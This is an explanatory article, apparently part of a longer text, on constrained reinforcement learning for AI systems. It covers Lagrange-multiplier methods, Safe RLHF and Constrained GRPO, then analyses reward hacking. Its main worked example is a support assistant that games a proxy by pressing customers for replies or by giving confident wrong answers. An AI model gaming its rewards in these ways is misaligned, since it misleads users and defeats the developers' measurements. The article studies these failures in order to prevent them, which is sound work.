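
Here δ is the largest allowed distance between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest expected change in long-run cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. If δ is 0.01, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the allowance is 14, on top of a limit of 4. Per step, the company set a limit of 0.04 complaints but is guaranteed only that the expected rate won't exceed 0.18, which is worse than using style B all the time. The proof explains why small steps help, but its guarantee is too loose to be reassuring for a system that plans far ahead.

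CPO did much better in practice than its guarantee requires. On simulated robots, it kept costs close to the limit throughout training. The ordinary multiplier method usually brought costs close to the limit eventually, but only after exceeding it. In one task, a four-legged robot trained this way stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and costs rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. With fixed penalties in the same task, a weight of 1 did not enforce the limit, and a weight of 5 left the robot earning no reward.

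*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) followed a year later with a much simpler method. It subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step and trains an ordinary critic, a network that predicts future reward, on the result. The method can use a convenient stand-in for the cost when training the critic, while adjusting the multiplier λ according to the quantity the company actually wants to limit, such as average motor force. Tessler et al. prove that training converges to a policy within the limit, though not necessarily the best one. The proof assumes that the real limit holds wherever training could get stuck while reducing the stand-in cost.

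They tested it on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor force. Three finished slightly over, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. The fixed weights again gave erratic results. A weight of 0.1 left one robot over the limit and another within it but earning no reward. The learned multiplier did not always do better than training with no penalty. One walking robot trained with no penalty finished at 24.6% and earned a reward of 3,364, while the version with a learned multiplier finished at 25.2% and earned 592. That robot could evidently have met the limit with almost no loss of reward, but the method did not find a policy that did so.

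Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, dealt with the swings. They recognised the usual multiplier update as integral control, which engineers use in machines such as thermostats. It responds to the sum of all past errors, so it reacts late and then stays high for too long. PID control adds a term for the current error and one for how fast the cost is rising:

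λ = K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost

The engineer chooses the three K values, and λ again cannot go below zero. Suppose complaints have just risen from 0.05 to 0.08, the accumulated excess is 0.10 and each K is 50. The accumulated excess alone gives a multiplier of 5, so the assistant would go on favouring style B. The current excess of 0.04 adds 2 and the rise of 0.03 adds 1.5. The total of 8.5 is above 7.5, so training already pushes the policy towards A.

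On simulated robots, the added terms removed most of the oscillation and gave high reward with fewer violations than the ordinary method did at any setting. Making the ordinary update faster also removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to later work, so the evidence for this improvement is experimental.

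The units of the reward also affect training. If a company counts its reward in cents instead of dollars, the best policy stays the same, but the right multiplier becomes 100 times as large, and settings that worked before adjust it far too slowly. One method rescales the cost so that its influence on each update is comparable to the reward's.

Before the 2020 paper, the simple multiplier methods had performed at least as well as CPO in a benchmark from OpenAI. The multiplier is still the usual starting point, including for language models, and researchers are still trying to reduce its swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a newer kind of controller that includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. Its tests were also in simulation.

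### What a met limit still allows

A policy can meet an average limit while treating customers unequally. When the assistant uses style B a quarter of the time, three-quarters of customers face a 2% chance of having reason to complain and the other quarter face a 10% chance. The overall rate is 4%, which meets the company's limit. If the assistant found that style B earned the most reward with elderly customers, it could use B only with them and still comply. A company can set separate limits for separate groups if it knows which groups to protect. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is part of the research on limits that apply in each state, which are stricter than average limits and harder to train for.

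The policy may also break the limit while it is learning. The first three rounds in the table above had 0.10 complaints each, because the multiplier had to rise before it had any effect. This does no harm in a simulator, but an assistant that learns from real customers would annoy them while finding the right multiplier. Starting with a high multiplier avoids this, but Achiam and colleagues found that it could greatly reduce the reward.

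A policy that follows the method perfectly will end up exactly at its limit, because staying below it would mean giving up reward. This conflicts with the launch rule, since a policy whose true complaint rate equals the limit passes a non-inferiority test against that limit only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing a test with 20,000 conversations, the company would have to train to a limit of about 0.0367 and give up about 0.025 of reward. Achiam and colleagues build in a similar margin by adding a learned estimate of near-term risk to the cost.

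That estimate is a prediction, as are most estimates of delayed costs used in training. A customer may complain three weeks after the message that caused the complaint. The usual solution is a second critic, which predicts the future cost of each action. Suppose this critic was trained on too few late complaints and predicts a complaint rate of 0.06 for style B, when the true rate is 0.10. A method that relies on this prediction will treat B as safe to use in half of all conversations, and the true overall complaint rate will be 0.06, which is 50% above the limit.

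Measuring the cost separately, as Tessler and colleagues do, can correct this. If the multiplier responds to the real complaint rate, it keeps rising past 7.5 until, at 15, even the critic's low estimate makes B unattractive. The limit then holds on average despite the critic's error. But the correction works only if the complaints arrive before the company stops counting. If it stops after a week, the measurement misses the same complaints as the critic, and the multiplier settles too low.

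## Applying limits when training large models

Some things a company wants to limit in a language model, such as harmful advice, are hard to count automatically. Developers usually train a second model to estimate them, so the cost function, like the reward function, is learned.

### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Many chatbots learn from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to raise the reward model's score. A single preference has to cover everything people care about. When someone asks for help with a crime, the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one, and raters disagree about which to prefer.

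In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters about helpfulness and harm separately. Pairs of raters agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. Dai and colleagues then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings. The cost model also learned from labels marking each answer safe or unsafe, so a score above zero means "harmful" and one below zero means "safe".

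Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score below zero, but nobody can check every answer a chatbot might give, so they limited the average score. The average can meet the limit even when some answers are bad. If nine answers score −2 and one scores +15, the average is −0.3, which is within a limit of zero. They set the limit at zero in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two, and this mixture would fail the stricter limit.

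Training uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, to combine the two scores. An answer's advantage is how much better it did than expected, and the policy learns from:

combined advantage = (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) ÷ (1 + λ)

When λ is 1, reward and cost count equally, and when λ is 3, cost gets three-quarters of the weight. The multiplier itself changes according to:

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

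Suppose the step size α is 0.04, λ is 1, and the average cost is −1 against a limit of −3. The logarithm of λ rises by 0.08, so λ rises to about 1.08. Updating the logarithm instead of λ itself keeps λ positive.

After three rounds, human raters judged 2.45% of the chatbot's answers harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B, the small open model it started from. They also rated the answers more helpful. The limit was not the only possible cause, because each round also added new data, and the later rounds included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

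Dai and colleagues came closer to testing the limit itself when they compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and the middle weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than the multiplier. A weight between those tested might have done better, and the judge was another language model, GPT-4.

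Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished chatbot meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore requires the limit to hold with a high probability chosen in advance, much as a non-inferiority test does for a launch. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward against cost while the chatbot generates each answer, without changing the chatbot's parameters.

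### Scoring each answer against its group

Safe RLHF uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method that restricts how far each update can move the policy. PPO needs a critic to predict future reward, and for a language model, the critic is often as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, perhaps 16, and training compares them with each other:

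advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. If half the answers get a reward of 1 and half get 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes the answers with positive advantages more likely.

The obvious way to add limits is to combine the reward and the costs into one score and then apply this formula. With a reward R and two costs, C₁ and C₂, that gives:

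S = λ_R × R − λ₁ × C₁ − λ₂ × C₂

advantage = (S − average of S) ÷ (standard deviation of S)

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that each part's real influence is its multiplier times its own standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of S. The problem is that raising one multiplier also increases the standard deviation of S, which weakens the influence of every other part.

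Suppose the support assistant earns a reward for "solved" marks and incurs costs for complaints and overlong replies. Within a group, these three signals vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. All three multipliers start at 1, then the multiplier on length rises to 4.

| Part | Influence when length has a multiplier of 1 | Influence when length has a multiplier of 4 |
|---|---|---|
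| "Solved" marks | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Complaints | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Overlong replies | 0.65 | 0.96 |

The multiplier on length has quadrupled, but its influence has grown by less than half. The influence of the multiplier on complaints has fallen by almost two-thirds, although its value has not changed. If complaints then exceed their limit, their multiplier will rise, which will weaken the other two parts.

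Constrained GRPO normalises each part first and combines them afterwards:

advantage = λ_R × (R − average of R) ÷ (standard deviation of R) − λ₁ × (C₁ − average of C₁) ÷ (standard deviation of C₁) − λ₂ × (C₂ − average of C₂) ÷ (standard deviation of C₂)

The multiplier on complaints now has the same effect regardless of the spread of the total score. Girgis and colleagues also scale the multipliers to add up to 1. Raising one still takes weight from the others, but the amount no longer depends on how much each part varies.

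Separate normalisation is useful even without limits. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO gives more weight to whichever reward varies more. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the combined advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. In this experiment readability varied more, and under ordinary GRPO one model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese and wrote English instead. One of its English sentences scored 0.99 for readability. With separate normalisation, the model kept translating, and a judge model preferred its output to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% under ordinary GRPO.

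The drawback is that the multiplier is no longer the penalty for one complaint. If one reply in a group of 16 causes a complaint, its normalised cost is 3.9, but if eight do, each has a normalised cost of 1.0. A rare violation therefore gets almost four times the penalty of a common one. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original constrained problem.

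*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation for this reason, but that has risks too. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed it from ordinary GRPO when training a small model to use software tools. The model then produced the required output format 0% of the time, compared with 76% with the division and 81% with separate normalisation. The reward weights were fixed, though, and a multiplier on format errors would have kept rising until it changed the model's behaviour.

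### Results in driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues tested their method on a vision-language model that plans a car's next four seconds and had already learned from recorded human driving. The test score runs from 0 to 1 and is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures. Girgis and colleagues set three separate limits, requiring the car to avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the correct direction at least 99% of the time.

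| Training | Test score | Stayed in drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 0.445 | 62.5% | 0.968 |
| GRPO, hard gate | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| PPO with limits | 0.737 | 89.1% | 0.721 |
| GRPO with limits, combined first | 0.743 | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| GRPO with limits, normalised first | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

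The car made more progress with equal weights than with limits, but it left the road far more often. Even with limits, the best version stayed in the drivable area only 92.8% of the time, well short of the 99% target. It also missed the targets for collisions, at 95.7%, and, narrowly, for direction, at 98.9%. It had done better in training, where the scenes were easier. There it reached the road-area limit, and the multiplier on collisions then became the dominant one.

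With only 450 of these scenes, the gap between 0.743 and 0.774 is weak evidence for normalising first. However, normalising first also did better with both sets of fixed weights that Girgis and colleagues tried. In a second test, which started the car from positions that needed correcting, PPO with limits did slightly better, at 0.536 against 0.516.

Their other large test used school arithmetic problems. Training rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a limit. The table shows the results for models with 7 billion parameters, where the limit required 95% of answers to be correct. Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

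| Training | Correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO, no limits | 76.8% | 127 tokens |
| GRPO with limits, combined first | 73.1% | 120 tokens |
| GRPO with limits, normalised first | 88.7% | 257 tokens |
| PPO with limits | 89.1% | 328 tokens |

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, used half as many tokens, but its accuracy was 12 percentage points lower. PPO was slightly more accurate than Constrained GRPO, but its answers were longer and it required training a critic.

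Every version of Constrained GRPO that normalised first got fewer answers right on the test than its limit required. The smallest model got 71.2% right against a limit of 75%, the middle one 80.2% against 90%, and the largest 88.7% against 95%. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met these limits on the training problems. A company should therefore check whether its model meets the limits on prompts it has not trained on.

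Other groups have adopted the approach. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies Constrained GRPO to agents that choose clinical actions, and *AP-GRPO* (2026) combines separate normalisation with an adjustable multiplier to reconstruct impaired speech.

### Hard gates, soft limits and strict priorities

The hard gate in the driving test did worse than no reinforcement learning at all, yet gates that shut off something other than the whole reward have worked well elsewhere. In the driving test, a car that clipped the edge of the road scored zero, the same as one that drove into a field, so the model could not learn that one was worse. If all 16 plans in a group broke a rule, the model learned nothing from that group.

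Liu and colleagues used a gate that removes only the secondary reward. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve competition mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens, and an answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. Correctness kept its own reward, so the model could still learn from the difference between right and wrong answers. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the results were:

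| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, the model gave shorter but less accurate answers. Halving the weight on length barely changed this, because writing less is much easier to learn than solving harder problems. With the gate, accuracy rose above the original model's, and most of the overlong answers still disappeared.

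A gate of this kind has no effect once an answer has passed. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of eight answers. In one group, all eight are correct, but one is slightly too long and has a length score 0.01 below the others. Because normalisation stretches any difference to the same spread, that answer gets a score of −2.47. In another group, four answers are correct with full length scores and four are wrong. Each wrong answer gets −1.87, a smaller penalty than the one for the correct but slightly long answer. Constrained GRPO also stretches small differences in this way, though its multipliers can reduce their weight.

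CONCUR adjusts the secondary scores within each group so that an answer with a higher main score never gets a lower secondary score, and answers with a perfect main score all get the same secondary score. This comes close to a strict priority order, in which a secondary goal never overrides the main one. Across three models and 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing, CONCUR's default version averaged 4 to 6 points more than GDPO.

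On the smallest model, removing the secondary rewards altogether raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points over GDPO and lowered the writing score by 5.3. CONCUR kept most of the gain in mathematics and also beat GDPO on writing, but the length scores of correct mathematics answers fell as training went on. Part of the writing result may be specific to one judge, since the same model scored the writing in training and in the test. The gains over GDPO were smaller with a second judge.

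Applied to complaints about the support assistant, the three approaches would lead to different behaviour:

| Approach | Rule for the assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate on the whole reward | A reply that causes a complaint earns nothing | Training learns nothing from a group in which every reply fails |
| Soft limit | Keep complaints under 4% on average | Individual replies can still cause complaints |
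| Strict priority | Never accept more complaints in return for more "solved" marks | An assistant that avoids complaints by saying very little beats a useful one |

Giving correctness strict priority over brevity works well, because few people would accept a wrong answer just because it was shorter. Strict priority works poorly for complaints, because the company would accept a few to solve many more problems, and a limit lets it specify how many. Leng and colleagues did not compare CONCUR with a method that uses limits, so the evidence does not show which approach performs better on the same task.

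### Getting the final policy to settle

Ordinary multiplier training can swing between two bad policies for ever, as it did with the assistant that either answered and stopped (style A) or also pressed customers for confirmation (style B). Training for language models usually includes something that example lacked, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose this penalty has a strength of 0.1 and the starting model uses both styles equally. The best policy for a given multiplier is then:

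share of style B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(0.6 − 0.08λ) ÷ 0.1))

At a multiplier of 7.5, the assistant uses B half the time. At about 8.9, it uses B a quarter of the time, which meets the complaint limit of 0.04 exactly. The policy now changes smoothly with the multiplier, so there is one multiplier at which training could converge.

Ordinary updates can still circle around that point without reaching it. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) show this in an example with two actions, one of which the policy may choose at most 30% of the time. The ordinary method kept oscillating, but their optimistic version, which corrects each update much as Moskovitz and colleagues did for simulated robots, settled on the best policy.

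Li and colleagues add a proof for language models trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the policy can represent any distribution of answers, an upper bound on the final policy's distance from the best one shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, that rewards are bounded, and that the starting model gives every possible answer some probability. For a neural network, the proof shows only that the final policy ends up near the best one, within a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

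Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with the public reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic method met the safety limit, while the ordinary one ended up less safe. They deliberately made the test hard for the ordinary method by using a multiplier step size of 0.5, whereas Dai and colleagues had used 0.01 to 0.04. They applied the correction only to the multiplier and scored the results with learned reward and safety models, without human raters. The experiment therefore suggests that the optimistic method protects against step sizes that are too large, but gives little reason to expect it to improve a run that is already stable.

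### Choosing a cost, setting its limit and reading the multiplier

A cost is easiest to work with when it is 1 for an answer that breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, because the limit is then the share of answers allowed to break the rule, such as 1%. A limit of −3 on a learned harm score is harder to interpret.

If a model decides which answers break the rule, its errors affect the measured rate of violations. The cost model in the last round of Safe RLHF classified about 86% of answers correctly. If it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate, a chatbot that gives harmful answers 2% of the time will have a measured rate of about 15%. Training to keep the measured rate below 5% would then mainly discourage harmless answers that the cost model mislabels. Having people check a random sample of answers before training starts shows how large this problem is.

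The limit should start from the rate the company would accept at launch, with some margin for worse performance on new prompts. It also has to be achievable, because one impossible limit can stall progress on all the others. Girgis and colleagues gave smaller models lower correctness limits for this reason. Tightening a limit in stages, as Dai and colleagues did, is a reasonable way to find out how strict a limit a model can meet. When the limited quantity is a reward model's score, a natural limit is the overoptimisation point, beyond which higher scores go with worse true outcomes.

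During training, the multiplier shows how hard a limit is to meet. If it falls to zero, the policy meets the limit without any pressure. A multiplier that keeps rising means that the policy is still breaking the limit, which can happen for several reasons:

- Training needs more time. In this case, the cost should be falling.
- The model cannot meet the limit. To check, the company can train a copy on the cost alone. If even that copy exceeds the limit, the company needs a looser limit or a better model.
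- The multiplier has too little influence on the policy. In the driving test that combined the scores first, the road-area multiplier came close to its maximum of 1, yet the car kept leaving the road and its progress kept improving.
- Too few groups contain useful comparisons. If 1% of answers break a rule, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no violation at all (0.99¹⁶), and those groups give no information about the cost. Training on more of the prompts that cause violations helps.

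Letting the multiplier rise without finding out why it is rising is risky. Under Safe RLHF's formula, a multiplier of 99 gives the reward only 1% of the weight, so the support assistant would learn little except how to avoid complaints.

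## When a limit stops gaming and when it only moves it

A policy can meet its limits on complaints and repeat contacts and still earn its reward by gaming, because a limit on a secondary signal excludes only the gaming that moves that signal. The policy then shifts to whatever earns the most reward without moving that signal, which may be doing the task as intended or gaming in another way.

### Ten units of effort

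Suppose a system has ten units of effort to divide among three activities, and each unit has these effects:

| Activity | Proxy | True value | Guardrail metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Crude gaming | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Subtle gaming | +2 | −1 | 0 |

The support assistant could game the metric crudely by prompting customers after every message, which makes more of them write again. A subtler way would be to give confident wrong answers, because customers who believe them click "solved" and don't write again that week.

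Without a limit, the system puts all ten units into crude gaming, so the proxy reaches 30 and true value falls to −10. If the company lets the guardrail metric fall by at most 2, the system can put only two units into crude gaming. It puts the other eight into subtle gaming, which raises the proxy more than any other remaining option. The proxy is then 2 × 3 + 8 × 2 = 22, and true value is still −10.

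If subtle gaming added only 0.5 to the proxy, those eight units would go to honest work instead:

| Subtle gaming adds | Allowed fall in guardrail | Crude | Subtle | Honest | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no limit | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | −10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 22 | −10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

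The limit helps when the best way of gaming that the guardrail doesn't track raises the score less than honest work does. If it raises the score more, even the strictest limit on this guardrail doesn't help, and it can do harm. For example, if each unit of subtle gaming took 3 from true value, a limit of 2 would lower true value from −10 to −26.

Most real cases probably fall in between, because opportunities for gaming run out. For example, only some customers will believe a wrong answer. If subtle gaming added 2 per unit for the first three units and 0.5 per unit after that, the system would spend two units on crude gaming, three on subtle gaming and five on honest work. True value would be 0, which is better than −10 but worse than 6.

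The company cannot check the condition on its dashboard, because it depends on the payoff of something nobody is measuring. The size of the drop in the proxy is weak evidence. The limit lowers the proxy by 16 points when the system turns to honest work and by only 8 when it turns to subtle gaming. A surprisingly small drop is worth investigating, although the system may have found a good honest alternative.

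### Paying for the part that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in employment contracts. It models a worker who divides effort among several tasks and earns a fixed wage plus a commission on measured results. In the version most relevant here, attention to one task reduces attention to the others, and the worker will do some work without any commission.

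Their leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching curiosity and creative thinking and drill the tested skills instead. In a cruder case of gaming, a South Carolina teacher was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to improve her own rating.

If the worker doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best commission is:

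commission = value of measured work − value of unmeasured work × amount of it displaced

Suppose one more unit of drilling is worth 1 and displaces 0.6 units of teaching pupils to think. If a unit of that teaching is also worth 1, the best commission on test scores is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If it is worth 2, the same calculation gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the school should not reward test scores at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a customer who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. They prove that if the job is worthless without care, and the builder can shift attention freely between punctuality and care, the best contract is a fixed wage. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's attention away from care.

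The remedy of paying a fixed salary carries over only partly to machine learning. A builder on a salary still builds, but a policy trained from scratch can't learn without a reward. A chatbot that already gives decent answers before reinforcement learning is closer to the salaried builder, and training it lightly on the proxy resembles adding a small commission.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to restrict what the worker may do. They write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives" and expect more restrictions in jobs where performance is hard to measure. They assume it is easier to ban an activity than to police how much of it goes on. An office can forbid personal phone calls more easily than it can hold them to 2% of working hours. Similarly, a company that takes away the assistant's control over the contact form does not need a metric to detect whether the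 assistant is hiding the form.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, and that the system's behaviour responds at least partly to the evaluation. Effort then moves away from the uncovered qualities. They add that the gap in coverage grows as a system gets more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in its own way. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. With five checks per tool, coverage falls from 91% to under 10%.

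That count may overstate the problem, because one test of finished software can reveal faults in many pairs of tools at once. Their model also covers only neglect, since no activity in it lowers true value directly.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Leaving valued attributes out of a proxy can by itself do serious harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world where several attributes that people value compete for limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. One of its examples is a recommendation system with four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. True value is the sum of the four attributes, but the proxy counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality, leaving out content diversity and community well-being.

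The table gives a possible starting point and path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero:

| State | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Maximum with diversity held at 7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Maximum with both held at 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |

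Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce. Later, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh the gains in revenue and engagement. A guardrail on diversity improves the outcome here, but well-being still falls to its minimum.

If well-being could fall further, a guardrail on diversity would not be enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully optimising a proxy that omits some attributes leaves true value below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing the world too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Protecting diversity still leaves well-being out of the proxy, so the same argument applies.

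Holding every omitted attribute fixed removes the problem, since any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value. But the designers would need a complete list of what people care about and a way to hold everything on it constant. This limit also blocks good trades along with bad ones, as the last row of the table shows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose instead to change the proxy as the world changes. At each step, the designers choose the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. Small steps are then guaranteed to help if the system doesn't waste resources and people can react faster than it changes the world. In the example, this would lead towards the midway state. If the system may waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

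### Proxies that cannot be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe to optimise regardless of how the search proceeds. It defines a proxy as hackable if some change of policy could raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner, because it requires cleaning at least one more counted room, which makes up for any loss from skipping the kitchen.

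That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen every day gives an average proxy of 0 and an average true reward of 1. Cleaning only the attic on half of all days gives an average of 0.5 for both. Switching from the first policy to the second would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include an open set, roughly meaning that every action's probability can vary a little, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often each action occurs in each state. Outside those two exceptions, some small shift in these frequencies raises the proxy's sum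 and lowers the true reward's.

A limit seldom changes this. Multiplier training normally requires that at least one policy stay strictly within every limit, and policies close enough to that one also stay within the limits. The permitted policies therefore still include an open set, so the theorem applies.

The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, where an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement by requiring that the policies' frequencies of states and actions do not all lie on one line. Two versions always lie on a line, so they do not meet this condition. If one is truly better, an unhackable proxy that tells them apart must rank them correctly. But a company cannot know that a proxy is unhackable unless it already knows a good deal about the true ranking.

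A proxy reward can also be hackable without ever being hacked. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition counts policies that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test, which counts hacking only if the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from.

### Limiting the proxy itself

Instead of watching more signals, a company can limit how much proxy score it rewards, or how far the policy may move from one it trusts. Each kind of limit has its own gap:

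| What the company limits | What this restrains | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A secondary signal | Gaming that moves the signal | Gaming that the signal misses |
| The proxy | The pursuit of extreme scores | Gaming that reaches the cap |
| Distance from a trusted policy | Frequent use of behaviour that policy rarely shows | Very rare extremes, and simple habits that are cheap to keep up |

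In the ten-units example, suppose the company gives no credit for a proxy score above 10. Ten units of honest work reach the cap and produce a true value of 10. Five units of subtle gaming also reach it, but produce a true value of −5, and three and a third units of crude gaming reach it with a true value of about −3.3. The cap reduces the possible damage, but it gives the system no reason to choose honest work. If effort is penalized, crude gaming scores best because it reaches the cap with the least effort.

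A cap works better when the policy isn't gaming the score at the start and training stops soon after the score reaches the cap. The cap is hard to set because designers don't know at what score further gains stop being real. A cap can also remove information that matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading system whose designers clip its rewards to a narrow range. A large loss and a ruinous one would then earn the same reward, so training would not teach the system to distinguish them.

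### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of chatbots commonly limit distance instead, with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on training language models, calls that model the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(new policy's probability ÷ trusted policy's probability), over the new policy's answers

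The divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the trusted policy pressures customers in 1% of conversations and the new one does so in 50%. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(50) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.99), or about 1.6 nats. If the trusted policy did it a hundred times less often, in 0.01% of conversations, the divergence would be 3.9 nats, only about 2.3 more. If the trusted policy never did it, the divergence would be infinite.

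This kind of limit does not require anyone to list the ways of gaming in advance. If the trusted policy rarely pesters or gives confident wrong answers, the limit restrains both. It also restrains real improvements that the trusted policy would rarely make.

Kwa and colleagues show that how well a KL limit protects against gaming depends on the errors in the proxy. They write the proxy as true value plus an error, and ask how much a policy can gain from the error at a given KL. The gain depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

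Suppose that under the trusted policy, the chance of an error above t is 1 ÷ t². A new policy can leave almost all its answers alone and make the extreme ones slightly less rare:

| Extreme error | Chance under trusted policy | Chance under new policy | KL | Rise in average proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | about 20 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | about 20 |

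The policy could raise the proxy's average by any amount while keeping the KL arbitrarily small. True value would hardly change, because the policy changes so few answers. If the proxy were normally distributed instead, a KL of 0.08 nats could raise its average by at most 0.4 standard deviations, and a KL of 0.00015 nats by less than 0.02.

If true value has no upper bound, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the KL penalty makes true value grow without limit. Without independence, this can fail. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the errors follow a bell curve and average zero at every level of true value, but are large only for ordinary answers. Selecting for a very high proxy score then mostly selects ordinary answers with large errors, so average true value never gets far above normal.

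El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error distribution determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that the harmful form can occur even with light tails.

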